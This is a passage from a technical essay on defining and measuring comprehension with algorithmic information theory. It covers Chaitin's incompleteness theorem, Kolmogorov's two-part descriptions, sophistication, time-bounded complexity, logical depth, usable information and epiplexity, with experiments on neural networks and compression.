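The basic bound doesn't rule this out, since the computer receives a complete description of its surroundings at the start. But the computer can't finish by one o'clock. If it did, its memory at that time would have to contain a description of both the surroundings and that same memory, and such a description is longer than the memory. The computer can work out its state at one o'clock only after one o'clock, so it can't use the result to foresee its own choice.

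Wolpert also shows that a computer can meet his definition by what he calls cheating. Suppose the computer stores the initial state of its surroundings and then only counts until one o'clock. Afterwards, it calculates what state its surroundings were in at one o'clock and adds this to its memory, which now correctly describes the whole universe at that time. Describing itself was easy because it had only been counting. Isolating the computer from its surroundings prevents it from copying their state at one o'clock, but doesn't prevent this trick. A system can therefore simulate itself perfectly even when there is little about itself to comprehend.

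Wolpert argues that if both assumptions hold, we might be part of a simulation on a computer that we are running, and we could not discover this by any experiment.

### Can A prove that its description is the shortest?

Suppose A has a program that prints b. A can check that the program works by running it. To prove that no shorter program prints b, A would have to prove that K(b) is at least the program's length. Chaitin's incompleteness theorem shows that this is impossible once the program is long enough. For every consistent formal system F with enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that F can't prove K(w) > L for any string w, even though the inequality is true for all but finitely many strings.

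The proof adapts the earlier one that no program can compute K. A program searches all proofs in F until it finds one that K(w) > L for some string w, then prints w. If the program is about 5,000 bits long and L is 10,000, printing w would show that K(w) is at most about 5,000, which contradicts the proof it found, so F contains no such proof.

An astronomer who relied on the formal system F could never prove that a 12,000-bit program for a table of observations was the shortest possible, even if it was. If a shorter program exists, somebody may find it and prove that it works.

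The same argument works for conditional complexity if we give the search program a as input. F can't prove that K(b|a) exceeds any number of bits above some limit, so it can't prove that A lacks a large amount of information about B, even when that is almost certainly true, such as when b is a million fresh coin tosses.

Legg uses a similar search to show that nobody can prove that a sufficiently general predictor works. Suppose F could prove, for some predictor, that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A search program could find the proof and print the predictor. That program needs only about log n bits to state n, plus a constant. But any such predictor has a complexity of about n, so a program that short cannot print it when n is large. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. More powerful predictors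 exist, but nobody can prove that a particular one has this ability.

In *Gödel's Theorem and Information*, Chaitin (1982) concludes more broadly from his theorem that axioms can't yield a theorem containing more information than they do. He compares exceeding this limit to deriving a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. If he is right, L measures a formal system's power, and one could perhaps use it to grade how much a mathematician or a machine can comprehend.

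In *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (1998), the philosopher Panu Raatikainen rejects this interpretation. He argues that complex axioms need not be powerful. A huge, patternless list of equations such as 17 = 17 is very complex, but all of them follow from the single axiom that everything equals itself. He also thinks that Chaitin's comparison confuses a theorem with what it is about. The statement "K(w) > 1,000,000" can be short even though it attributes a large complexity to w.

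He then asks what determines the smallest possible L. If all programs are listed in order of size, there is a first one that never halts but that F can't prove never halts. As far as F can show, this program might eventually print w, so F can't prove that w needs a larger program. The limit therefore depends on where this program comes in the list. If we add to F the true axiom that this program never halts, the limit rises. If we add a similar axiom about some later program, the limit stays the same, although there is no reason to think the first extension is more powerful than the second.

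Raatikainen adds enough axioms of this kind to a very weak system of arithmetic to give it a higher limit than second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for all ordinary mathematics. The weak system still proves hardly any mathematics. He also shows that one can number the programs so that the limit is zero for every sound system from elementary arithmetic up to standard set theory. That numbering is as contrived as Müller's rigged machine, but the weak system with added axioms is a problem for Chaitin's interpretation even on an ordinary machine.

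Raatikainen doesn't dispute the theorem. On a fixed reference machine, Chaitin's proof still shows that L need not exceed the complexity of the formal system by more than a constant. But the actual limit may be lower, and it doesn't rank systems by power. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) examines whether later refinements of the theorem could vindicate Chaitin's claims. The upper bound is enough to show that A can't prove that a long description of B is the shortest, but L doesn't measure how much A comprehends.

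## Does full comprehension include accidental details?

Under the relational definition, full comprehension includes accidental details, because K(b) counts every bit of b, whether or not it belongs to a pattern. Suppose B is a machine that prints a million binary digits. Each digit is a one with probability 1/10, independently of the others, and b is a typical record with 100,000 ones. By the formula n·H(p), K(b) is about 469,000 bits. The engineer who built the machine knows exactly how it works, but that knowledge takes only a few dozen bits to state, so her shared fraction is about 0.01 per cent, while a memory stick with a copy of the record has a shared fraction of nearly 100 per cent.

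We could avoid the problem by letting b be the machine's rule instead of its record. But often we have only the record and are trying to find the rule. We then need a way to separate the regularities in b from its accidental details.

### Describing a string in two parts

Kolmogorov suggested a way to do this in 1974. We first specify a finite set S of strings that includes b. We then say which member of S is b by giving its position in a list of the members. If S has |S| members, the position takes log|S| bits. Since the two parts together determine b,

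K(b) ≤ K(S) + log|S| + constant,

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints the complete list of members and halts. The set serves as a model of b. It states some properties that b has, and the position supplies everything else.

Three possible models of the machine's record show how the bits can be divided. The figures leave out the fixed routines that every program needs.

| Set | Bits to specify the set | Bits to pick out b | Total |
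|---|---|---|---|
| All million-bit strings | 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,030 |
| Million-bit strings with 100,000 ones | 56 | about 469,000 | about 469,000 |
| b alone | about 469,000 | 0 | about 469,000 |

The set of all million-bit strings doesn't capture the shortage of ones in b, which makes the total description more than half a million bits longer than necessary. The set that contains only b gives the shortest possible total, but with it, every digit counts as part of the pattern. The set of million-bit strings with 100,000 ones gives the same total with a model of only 56 bits.

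Many other sets achieve this total. For example, we could cut the list of strings with 100,000 ones into 1,024 equal parts and keep only the part that contains b. Specifying the part takes 10 more bits, and specifying b's position within it takes 10 fewer. We could keep cutting until only b was left, but each cut merely moves accidental bits into the model.

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the size of the smallest set available for each length of model:

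h_b(α) = min { log|S| : b is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

For the machine's record, the function is about 1,000,000 at α = 30 and drops to about 469,000 at α = 56. From there it falls by one bit for each bit added to the model, and reaches zero when α is about 469,000. The sum α + h_b(α) is never less than K(b), apart from a constant. The minimal sufficient statistic is the shortest program for the simplest set for which the sum gets that low. Here, it is the 56-bit description of the set of strings with 100,000 ones.

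The constant leaves some doubt about what belongs to the pattern. If the machine had printed 100,137 ones, the extra 137 would have been an accident, but the set would still specify the exact count. We could instead use a model that specifies only that each digit is a one with probability 1/10. The total lengths of the two descriptions differ by a few dozen bits at most, which is too little for the theory to settle whether the exact count belongs to the pattern.

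### Good models and bloated ones

A set can be a poor model of a string that belongs to it. The set S of all million-bit strings with exactly 100,000 ones includes the string of 100,000 ones followed by 900,000 zeros, but someone who knew only that the string was in S would miss its obvious pattern. Given S, this string takes a few bits to describe, whereas an ordinary member takes about log|S| bits, the length of its index in a list of S. Grünwald and Vitányi call a string typical of a set if, given the set, it has no description much shorter than its index.

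However, typicality is not enough. Suppose we remove one patternless string y, unrelated to b, from the set of strings with 100,000 ones. The record b is still typical of the remaining set, but specifying that set takes about 469,000 extra bits, all of which describe y.

*Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) surveys results that show how to avoid such bloated models. If a model contains many bits that cannot be recovered from b, then b must have many equally good models, such as those we get by removing other strings instead of y. Whenever b has that many, we can construct a simpler model in which b is about as typical.

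Nobody can compute how typical b is of each competing model that scientists propose. But they can add the length of each model's program to the number of bits still needed to pick out b, and prefer the model with the lowest total. This is the minimum description length principle. Apart from logarithmic terms, it leads to models as good as those found by checking typicality directly.

### Comprehension without the accidents

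We can now replace b in the relational definition with its minimal sufficient statistic, S*:

A fully comprehends B, to within c bits, if K(S*|a) ≤ c.

The engineer who built the machine meets this condition. She cannot reproduce the record, but she can produce others like it. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a channel with limited capacity. The sender can say that it is a picture of rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

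The memory stick still meets the condition, since a short program can count the ones in its copy. This is true in general because any string b nearly determines its own minimal models. The new definition no longer requires A to store the noise, but it does not exclude an archive that does.

This definition also gives an odd result for Chaitin's Omega. The first million bits of Omega are incompressible, so they are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, and their minimal sufficient statistic specifies little more than their length. Someone who mistook them for coin tosses and didn't know that they encode which programs halt would still fully comprehend them by this definition, although nobody comprehends them by Chaitin's own definition.

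### How much is there to comprehend?

If comprehending B means having its minimal sufficient statistic, then K(S*) measures how much there is to comprehend. Moshe Koppel defined a similar quantity in the 1980s and called it sophistication. He divided a description of b into a program P and data D, where P prints b when given D. The sophistication of b is the length of the shortest P for which some D makes the two together at most c bits longer than the shortest description of b.

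Koppel required P to halt on every input of the same length as D. Without this condition, P could be a general interpreter and D the shortest program for b, so every string would have the same low sophistication. The outputs that P can produce form a set like S, so the two approaches give similar results.

Sophistication is low for both very regular and very irregular strings. The sophistication of a million alternating digits cannot be much higher than their complexity, which is about 230 bits. A program of about 30 bits, plus a fixed routine, can describe every regularity in a million coin tosses.

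The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a third measure, effective complexity, in the 1990s. They represent the regularities of b by an ensemble, a collection of possible strings, each with a probability. The best ensemble has the lowest sum of complexity and Shannon entropy, and its complexity is the effective complexity of b. If all the strings in the ensemble are equally likely, its entropy is log|S|, so the sum is the length of a two-part description. The main difference is that Gell-Mann and Lloyd let the investigator decide which features of b the ensemble must preserve.

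The lamp box's haphazard wiring, which takes 20,000 bits to record, shows why this might be useful. Suppose the circuit is a typical member of the set of all circuits of its size that light the lamp exactly for primes. A few hundred bits specify that set, and a mathematician who has noticed that the lamp lights for primes has those bits. By the new definition, she fully comprehends the box even if b is its wiring diagram. But an electrician repairing the box needs to know where the wires go. If he requires the ensemble to preserve the wiring, the effective complexity rises to about 20,000 bits.

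The philosopher James McAllister has objected that effective complexity has no unique value. He is right if the purpose of the investigation is unspecified. Specifying a purpose may give a unique value, but that value depends on the purpose as well as on B. This seems acceptable for comprehension, because the mathematician and the electrician want to understand different things about the box.

### Do scientists compress their data?

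McAllister also argues, in *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data* (2003), that empirical data sets are incompressible because every data point depends partly on perturbations, which are causes that follow no pattern. If he is right, Chaitin's account of a theory as a short program for the observations fails for real observations.

McAllister's premise is plausible, but his conclusion doesn't follow from it. The table of Mars's positions has 73,000 angles of 20 bits each. Suppose observational errors make the last five bits of every angle unpredictable. No law can compress those 365,000 bits, but an 8,000-bit program can still supply the other 15 bits of each angle. The whole table then takes about 373,000 bits instead of 1,460,000, or 74 per cent less. It would be incompressible only if the errors made all 20 bits of each angle unpredictable.

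Charles Twardy, Steve Gardner and David Dowe made the case for compressibility in 2005, with both theoretical arguments and evidence from data. They used minimum message length, a statistical method that also describes data in two parts. If a theory T has a probability of P(T) before we see the data D, stating it takes −log P(T) bits. Stating the data with its help takes another −log P(D|T) bits. The total is

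−log P(T) − log P(D|T) = −log [P(T) · P(D|T)].

By Bayes' theorem, the product in brackets is proportional to the probability of the theory given the data, so the theory with the shortest message is the most probable. McAllister answered them in *Algorithmic Compression of Empirical Data* (2005).

Twardy, Gardner and Dowe are right that data with errors can be compressed. Their result about the most probable theory is also correct, but it depends on the probabilities that people assign to theories beforehand. It also doesn't show that astronomers aim to compress their tables, since a good theory might compress them as a side effect.

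McAllister's point about perturbations shows that a law alone almost never reproduces the data. Newton's theory generates the table that astronomers recorded only if we add 365,000 bits of errors, which no astronomer would regard as part of the theory. Chaitin's account therefore needs a second part for the errors.

The amount of compression is also a poor guide to whether somebody has found a regularity, because data can be almost incompressible and still provide overwhelming evidence of one. Suppose 51 per cent of a million binary digits are ones. Knowing this shortens the description by only about 290 bits, or 0.03 per cent, and stating the count uses up some of the saving. But the chance that the results of a million fair coin tosses could be shortened by even 200 bits is less than 1 in 2^200.

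This matters for the more ambitious claim that the laws of nature are the algorithms in the best compression of all empirical data. Wheeler (2019), in *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, argues that three sources of evidence, including the practice of science, suggest that the universe as a whole is incompressible. On this account, a strictly incompressible universe would have no laws, but if the universe were merely very noisy, its laws could still form the first part of a two-part description, even if the second part were far longer.

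### When the statistic is about something else

A more serious objection is mathematical. Vereshchagin and Shen consider a digitised copy of a very old recording, with noise from dust and scratches. Its minimal sufficient statistic may have nothing to do with the music, though we might hope that it would specify the original music and the general character of the noise, leaving only the individual scratches for the second part of the description. If it did, restoring the recording would mean finding the statistic.

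Given a number m, we can run all programs of up to m bits in parallel and list each string when a program first outputs it. The list eventually contains every string of complexity m or less, about 2^m strings in all. We can then divide the list into blocks whose sizes are decreasing powers of two. For example, a list of 13 strings would have blocks of 8, 4 and 1.

We need only m and about the first i binary digits of the list's length to specify a block of 2^(m−i) strings, because we can run the programs until they have produced enough strings to complete the block. Picking out one string from the block takes another m − i bits. The total is about m, so if m is close to K(b), the block containing b is a sufficient statistic, apart from logarithmic terms.

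For the record with 100,000 ones, m is about 469,000. The record is far from the end of the list, so i is small and we can specify its block in few bits. By the theory's standards, this block is as good a model as the set of strings with 100,000 ones. But from it we learn only that b has a complexity of at most about 469,000 bits and roughly when it appeared in the list. A digitised symphony of the same complexity could be in the same block.

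If b comes very near the end of the list, its block is small, and specifying the block takes many bits, say i. Vereshchagin and Shen show that these i bits contain essentially the same information as the number of strings of complexity up to i. Anyone who knows that number can work out which programs of up to about i bits halt. So the long description of this statistic contains facts about computation in general instead of facts about b.

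One can construct a string for which this is unavoidable. Fewer than 2^300,001 sets have a complexity of at most 300,000 bits and contain at most 2^690,000 strings each. Together they contain fewer than 2^990,001 strings, so they miss most million-bit strings. Let u be the first million-bit string that none of them contains.

To find u, we need to know when all the programs of up to 300,000 bits that will ever halt have done so. The longest-running of these programs is enough, because we can wait for it to finish, so K(u) is little more than 300,000 bits. But any model of 300,000 bits or fewer leaves more than 690,000 bits for picking out u, so no such model is sufficient. The sophistication of u is therefore at least 300,000 bits, and those bits contain information about which programs halt.

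Strings like u are very unlikely to arise in practice. The probability that a program with access to coin tosses prints an n-bit string whose good models all need more than α bits is at most about 2^(−α) times a fixed power of n. This is because such a string contains a lot of information about halting, and a random process is unlikely to produce much information about any string fixed in advance.

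If the music came from a simple computable process that involved chance, its minimal sufficient statistic is almost certainly tiny. Another theorem in the survey shows that adding independent noise to a string hardly changes the complexity of its good models, so the statistic of the scratched recording is also tiny. It is too small to contain the music, which ends up in the second part of the description along with the scratches. Under the new definition, somebody could therefore fully comprehend the recording without knowing any of the music.

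### Limiting the models

One remedy is to allow only models from a family chosen in advance. For the recording, each model could be the set of all strings that differ from a central string in at most a given number of places. This excludes the blocks from the list. Suppose the clean recording is a million bits long, with a complexity of 50,000 bits, and the scratches have flipped 1 per cent of its bits. The set centred on the clean recording takes little more than 50,000 bits to specify, and picking out the scratched version takes about 81,000 more. Unless a simpler central string gives as low a total, the minimal statistic in this family specifies the music.

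Most of the theory still works for suitable families of models, although some results become less precise. But the choice of family can determine whether we find any regularity. Vereshchagin and Shen describe strings that have a very simple and accurate model when any model is allowed, but no good model of the kind used for the recording. Choosing a family means assuming something about how b arose. The boundary between regularity and accident therefore depends partly on that assumption, and two people who disagree about it can reach different conclusions about whether A comprehends B.

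Another remedy keeps all finite sets as candidate models but requires a short program that halts on every input and computes the model from b. Vereshchagin and Shen call such models strong. They show that a strong model is essentially one class in a simple scheme that sorts strings into non-overlapping classes. The set of strings with 100,000 ones is strong, because a program can count the ones in any string and list all strings of the same length with the same count.

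For some strings, this requirement works as intended. The survey gives Alexey Milovanov's proof that certain strings have a strong model but no strong block of about the same size and complexity. If b has a strong minimal sufficient statistic, a short program that always halts can compute that statistic from any other sufficient statistic for b. Two people who removed the noise from b in different ways could therefore arrive at the same model.

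However, other strings have good models but no strong ones of similar quality. The requirement also does not rule out blocks that take only a few dozen bits to specify. A program can ignore its input and print such a block, so the block always counts as strong. The requirement therefore still allows the uninformative model of the machine's record and the model that leaves out the music.

Those models take longer to use than the informative ones. Checking whether a million-bit string has 100,000 ones takes about a million steps. The obvious way to check whether a string belongs to a particular block is to generate the list, which could require running about 2^469,000 programs.

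## What changes when computing time is limited?

The relational definition credits A with everything that follows from what it holds, because K(b|a) measures only the bits A lacks, not the steps needed to derive b from a. In chess, for example, let b be the table of perfect play, which lists the best move for every legal position. The table has more than 10⁴⁰ entries, so nobody has computed it. But suppose a 10,000-bit program could do so by working through every continuation, and that 9,500 of those bits state the rules. Someone who has just learned the rules lacks only the other 500 bits. Her shared fraction is 95 per cent, so a world champion can score at most five percentage points higher. With an allowance of 500 bits, she counts as fully comprehending chess.

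Mathematics has the same problem. Given a set of axioms and a theorem that follows from them, a short program can check all possible proofs in order of length and print the first valid one. Mathematicians in 1950 could state Fermat's last theorem and the axioms of set theory. By the relational definition, they fully comprehended a proof of the theorem, although Andrew Wiles did not find one until the 1990s.

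*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises this difficulty about AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing only against itself, with no human games to learn from. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so the trained network has low complexity, even though it fills megabytes. Measured by K, AlphaZero therefore learned almost nothing in thousands of hours of computing.

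### A text that A holds and can't read

Now let b be a gigabyte of English text that compresses to two billion bits, and suppose A holds only an encrypted copy. A program containing the 128-bit key and a 5,000-bit deciphering routine turns the copy into the text. K(b|a) is therefore at most about 5,128 bits, and the shared fraction is above 99.999 per cent. But A can't read the text, because it doesn't have the key, and trying every key at a trillion keys a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

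A already has enough information to determine the key. Almost certainly, only one key turns the copy into readable English, so a program could try every key and print the one result that makes sense, but A doesn't have enough time to run it.

An archive that holds the text in plain English, but with every tenth page deleted, lacks 200 million bits and has a shared fraction of 90 per cent, yet its owner can follow most of the text. The 128 bits of the key therefore matter more to a reader than 200 million bits of text, and no definition that merely counts bits can reflect this difference in value.

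*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme version. A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Let f be a one-way function that sends every n-bit string to a different n-bit string, and let x be n coin tosses. Since f(x) determines x, the two share all n bits of information. But given only f(x) and a random selection of positions in x, no polynomial-time method can predict appreciably better than guessing whether the bits at those positions include an odd number of ones. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography depends on them.

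### Putting a limit on the program

The obvious remedy is to count only programs that finish in time. The time-bounded complexity of b given a is

K^t(b|a) = min { l(p) : U(p, a) = b within t steps }.

As t increases, this number never rises, and it eventually reaches K(b|a). Unlike K(b|a), the time-limited number is computable, because we can run every program up to the relevant length for t steps and then stop.

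K^t(b|a) has no value for the chess table at any realistic t, because printing 10⁴⁰ entries takes too long. This excludes the beginner, but it would also exclude a machine that named the best move in any position within a second. We can repair the definition by requiring a program that gives the best move in any one position within t steps. If t is 10¹², the beginner almost certainly fails, because nobody knows a short program that plays perfectly at that speed. The champion scores higher than the beginner because the champion's judgement is right more often, which leaves fewer corrections to list. But if t is 10⁵⁰, the exhaustive search has time to finish, so the beginner fully comprehends chess again under this definition, even though only t has changed.

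Cryptographers use such gaps. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026) relies on functions that a computer can evaluate in T steps, but whose output has high time-bounded complexity, even given the input, for any time limit far below T.

In the encryption case, the time limit changes almost nothing. A program that already contains the key deciphers the gigabyte in perhaps 10¹¹ steps, which takes a computer a minute or two, so K^t(b|a) is still at most 5,128 bits. The limit excludes only the program that tries all the keys. It applies to a program's running time, not to the time A would need to find the program.

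*The program is still there* (2026) proves that this gap can be very large if one-way functions exist. In that case, there are N-bit strings that a fast program of about √N bits can print, but no polynomial-time method has more than a negligible chance of finding even a fast program of N/2 bits. The result concerns large N, but as an illustration, a million-bit string could have a fast program of about 1,000 bits while nobody could find one of 500,000. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) reports a related gap for prediction. On the same assumption, fast programs can compress some infinite sequences more than any fast betting strategy can exploit.

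Measuring K^t is itself hard. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) describes a theorem of Liu and Pass that one-way functions exist if and only if every fast method of computing K^t gives wrong answers on a certain share of strings. An efficient and reliable way to measure time-bounded complexity would therefore make most cryptography impossible.

The time limit does help with the detective and the stranger, whose shared fractions were equal because mutual information is symmetric. With limited time, A can comprehend B without B comprehending A. For example, multiplying two 1,000-bit primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product on an ordinary computer, so the primes can help with finding the product far more than the other way round. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) reports that one-way functions exist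 exactly when symmetry fails, on average, for a randomised version of time-bounded complexity.

### Adding the logarithm of the time

Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, has no cut-off. It adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(b|a) = min { l(p) + log t : U(p, a) = b in t steps }.

The logarithm makes sense if A has to find the program by searching. Suppose A can recognise b when it appears, and runs all programs in parallel, giving each program of length l about 2^(−l) of the computing time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after a total of about 2^l · t steps, and the logarithm of that is l + log t. Adding one bit to the program increases this sum as much as doubling t does. This equivalence is right for the key, because a program must either contain the key's 128 bits or try up to 2¹²⁸ keys.

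But the shared fraction is still wrong if we use Kt instead of K. If the chess table takes 10⁵⁰ steps to compute, the time adds only 166 bits. Kt(b|a) is then 666 bits and Kt(b) is 10,166, so the beginner's score falls from 95 to 93 per cent. The encrypted copy's score stays above 99.999 per cent, because 128 bits are negligible compared with two billion.

We could drop the fraction and set a limit on Kt(b|a) instead. Suppose A already has routines for copying, deciphering and searching, and that 100 bits are enough to start any of them. Extracting the text from a plain copy takes about eight billion steps, which brings the total to 133 bits. The encrypted copy needs 265 bits, of which 128 are the key and 37 are for running time. The chess table needs 266. With a limit of 200 bits, the plain copy would pass, while the encrypted copy and the beginner would fail, as they should. However, a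 plain copy with a single page missing would also fail, because supplying that page takes about 6,000 bits. The limit therefore gives too much weight to the missing page, whereas the fraction gave too little to the key.

### Logical depth

In 1988, Charles Bennett proposed keeping length and time apart. The logical depth of b is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to print it:

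depth_s(b) = min { t : U(p) = b in t steps, for some p with l(p) ≤ K(b) + s }.

The slack, s, is there because one program can be a few bits shorter than another and take vastly longer to run.

A million coin tosses are shallow, because a program that contains them is nearly the shortest possible and prints them at once. A million alternating digits are also shallow. But a table of the results of perfect play from a million chess positions would be very deep, unless there is a short and fast way to work them out. Depth therefore measures how much computation someone avoids by having the string. The table is still deep for someone who has the rules of chess, so depth captures what the beginner is missing.

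Depth is less helpful with the encrypted text, because the text is out of reach or easily available depending on how much slack we allow, and nothing about A or B determines that amount. Given the copy, the shortest program may leave out the key and try all 2¹²⁸ possibilities. With 50 bits of slack, the program can include 50 bits of the key and try only 2⁷⁸. With about 128 bits, it can include the whole key and finish in a minute or two.

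Finzi and colleagues note that later work showed depth to be equivalent to sophistication, the size of the smallest good model of b. The busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run, converts between the two. It grows faster than any computable function, so even a depth of 10⁵⁰ steps corresponds to very little sophistication.

### When nothing is faster than running the process

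In the cellular automaton called rule 170, each cell copies the one to its upper right, so we can find a cell's colour after a million steps by looking a million places to the right in the first row. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose pictures look random, and finding one cell's colour after a million steps by simulation means updating about 10¹² other cells.

Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, but *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) observes that the concept lacked a robust formal definition. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011), Zwirn and Delahaye proposed one. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if any computation of f(n) must follow approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). They proved that if a process is irreducible in this sense,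 no computation of its nth state is faster than simulating it step by step. The theorem does not establish whether rule 30 is such a process.

An irreducible process may still be comprehensible in some respects. It may be easy to describe, since eight bits specify rule 30, and A can simulate it by applying the rule. A can even predict it if A's hardware is faster than the process, because irreducibility only prevents A from skipping steps. Irreducibility also concerns exact states, so other properties may still be easy to predict. For example, a few numbers are enough to predict the pressure of a gas, even if no shortcut exists for computing the collisions of its molecules.

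Explanation is harder, because the only full answer to why a cell in the millionth row is black may be a list of 10¹² updates. Each update is trivial, and the list adds nothing to the statement that the cells followed the rule. It seems reasonable to say that a person who knows the rule, and knows that there is no shortcut, comprehends the process but has no further insight into that cell, because there is no other regularity to find.

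### Information that A can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with the observer's abilities. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to A. Each method turns an observation X into probabilities for an unknown Y. With the best method in V, the average surprise that remains is

H_V(Y|X) = min { E[−log f(Y|X)] : f in V }.

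If H_V(Y) is the same quantity when A observes nothing, the usable information is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information.

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack or not, and an encrypted order states its plan. By Shannon's measure, the order carries one bit about the plan, encrypted or not. An analyst without the key can do no better than even odds, so for him the usable information is zero. If he gets the order deciphered and can then always give the right answer a probability of 90 per cent, the usable information rises to about 0.85 bits. Processing a message can thus create usable information, though it cannot create Shannon information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of usable information for single cases, which can be negative.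 If the analyst reads the order and gives the true answer a probability of only 10 per cent, the value is about −2.3 bits.

Usable information also gives the right result for chess. Let X be a position, Y the result of perfect play, and V whatever a player can work out in a minute. A champion has more usable information than a beginner, although both know the rules. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate usable information from samples. For linear predictors, quadrupling the sample halves their bound on the error.

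V is difficult to choose. If V contains every fast program, it contains one with the enemy's key built in, and the encrypted orders count as fully usable by an analyst who has never seen the key. Finzi and colleagues similarly criticize the measure for limiting the time for using a model but not the time for finding it. We can exclude the program with the key by limiting V to methods that A could discover, but then we have to know a good deal about what A comprehends before we can measure it.

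### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, which adds a time limit to the two-part description. Let X be random data and let P range over programs that can assign probabilities to X, and generate samples, within T steps. Choose the program P* that minimises

l(P) + E[log 1/P(X)].

The length of P*, called the epiplexity S_T(X), measures the structure that an observer with T steps can find. The remaining term, called the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), measures what looks random to that observer.

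A pseudorandom generator shows how time-bounded entropy and epiplexity differ from K^t. It stretches a short random seed into a long string that no polynomial-time test can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 1,000 bits and the output has a million, K^t of the output is little more than 1,000 bits plus the length of the generator. Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full million bits and the epiplexity is nearly constant. The results differ because P* has to work on average over all seeds, so it can't contain the seed that produced a particular output.

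For the same reason, though, the encryption case is only partly solved. Encrypted text counts as noise if the enemy picks a new key every time, but if the key is fixed, a competing program may have it built in, and the text then no longer counts as noise. The formal definition does not count the work of finding P*. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) likewise describes epiplexity as a static quantity, independent of how anyone learns. Only the practical estimates include the work of learning, because they train a neural network within the time limit.

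The simpler estimate adds up how far the network's loss, the number of bits it needs to encode each new piece of data, exceeds its final value during training. If the excess averages half a bit over a billion pieces, the estimate is 500 million bits. Data scores low if the network learns it at once or never learns it. Finzi and colleagues admit that this estimate isn't rigorous, since it relies on the symmetry of information, which fails under time limits. They also use a stricter method that encodes how one network learns from another. This method takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data in a similar order.

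In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. They quickly mastered rule 15, which has a simple inverse, and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving on rule 54, which produces complex but partly predictable patterns. Only rule 54 had high epiplexity, although K is nearly the same for all three rules.

A further experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as those networks learned more of the patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped, probably because they had learned the rule itself. An observer without enough computing time to run the process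 may therefore need more concepts than one who has enough.

Predicting B can also take more structure than producing it. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols follows another, and showed the network the table with some parts hidden. The network learned to use the visible parts and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence, whereas the program that generated the sequences did not have to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher with part of the table hidden than with all or none of it hidden.

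The order of the data mattered for networks trained on records of chess games. Some networks read the moves and then the final position, while others read the same games with the position first and had to work out the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from it did as well as the others on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. This suggests that they had learned more about chess positions.

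Among the ordinary data tested, web text had the highest epiplexity at a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random to the networks. Finzi and colleagues prove only that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

### Does more structure mean better understanding?

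A network that has learned general structure should do better on new kinds of tasks. Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, some of whom helped to propose epiplexity, call this hypothesis "largely untested" in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026). They trained separate language models on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven other tests. With only five points, this is weak evidence (p = 0.05). They then chose training data to raise epiplexity. Their larger models averaged 43.3 per cent on ten tests, slightly above the 42.8 for the best existing method and 42.2 without selection.

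Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built two artificial data sets to separate how much structure data has from how useful it is for a later task. One set had elaborate repeating patterns but contained the clue needed for the task in only 10 per cent of its sequences, while the other had simpler patterns and contained the clue in 95 per cent. The elaborate set scored higher for total learned structure in all three runs. Networks trained on the simpler set were more accurate on the later task by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs, and slightly less accurate in the third.

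Li's score differs from epiplexity, however, because it rewards a low final loss, whereas in the chess experiment the order that was harder to predict had the higher epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues had already warned that a network can learn a lot of structure irrelevant to a given task. The experiment still illustrates a problem for any measure of comprehension that only adds up structure. Somebody could learn every chess opening ever played and still not know how to win with a rook and king against a lone king.

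## What have measurements on people and machines shown?

Nobody can compute K(b|a) in general, so measuring comprehension requires a substitute, usually one based on the size of compressed files. Compressed size gives only an upper bound on K and depends on the compressor. One standard test file contains the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia from March 2006. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues report in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that gzip shrinks this file to 32.3 per cent of its size and LZMA2, the method used in 7-Zip, to 23.0 per cent.

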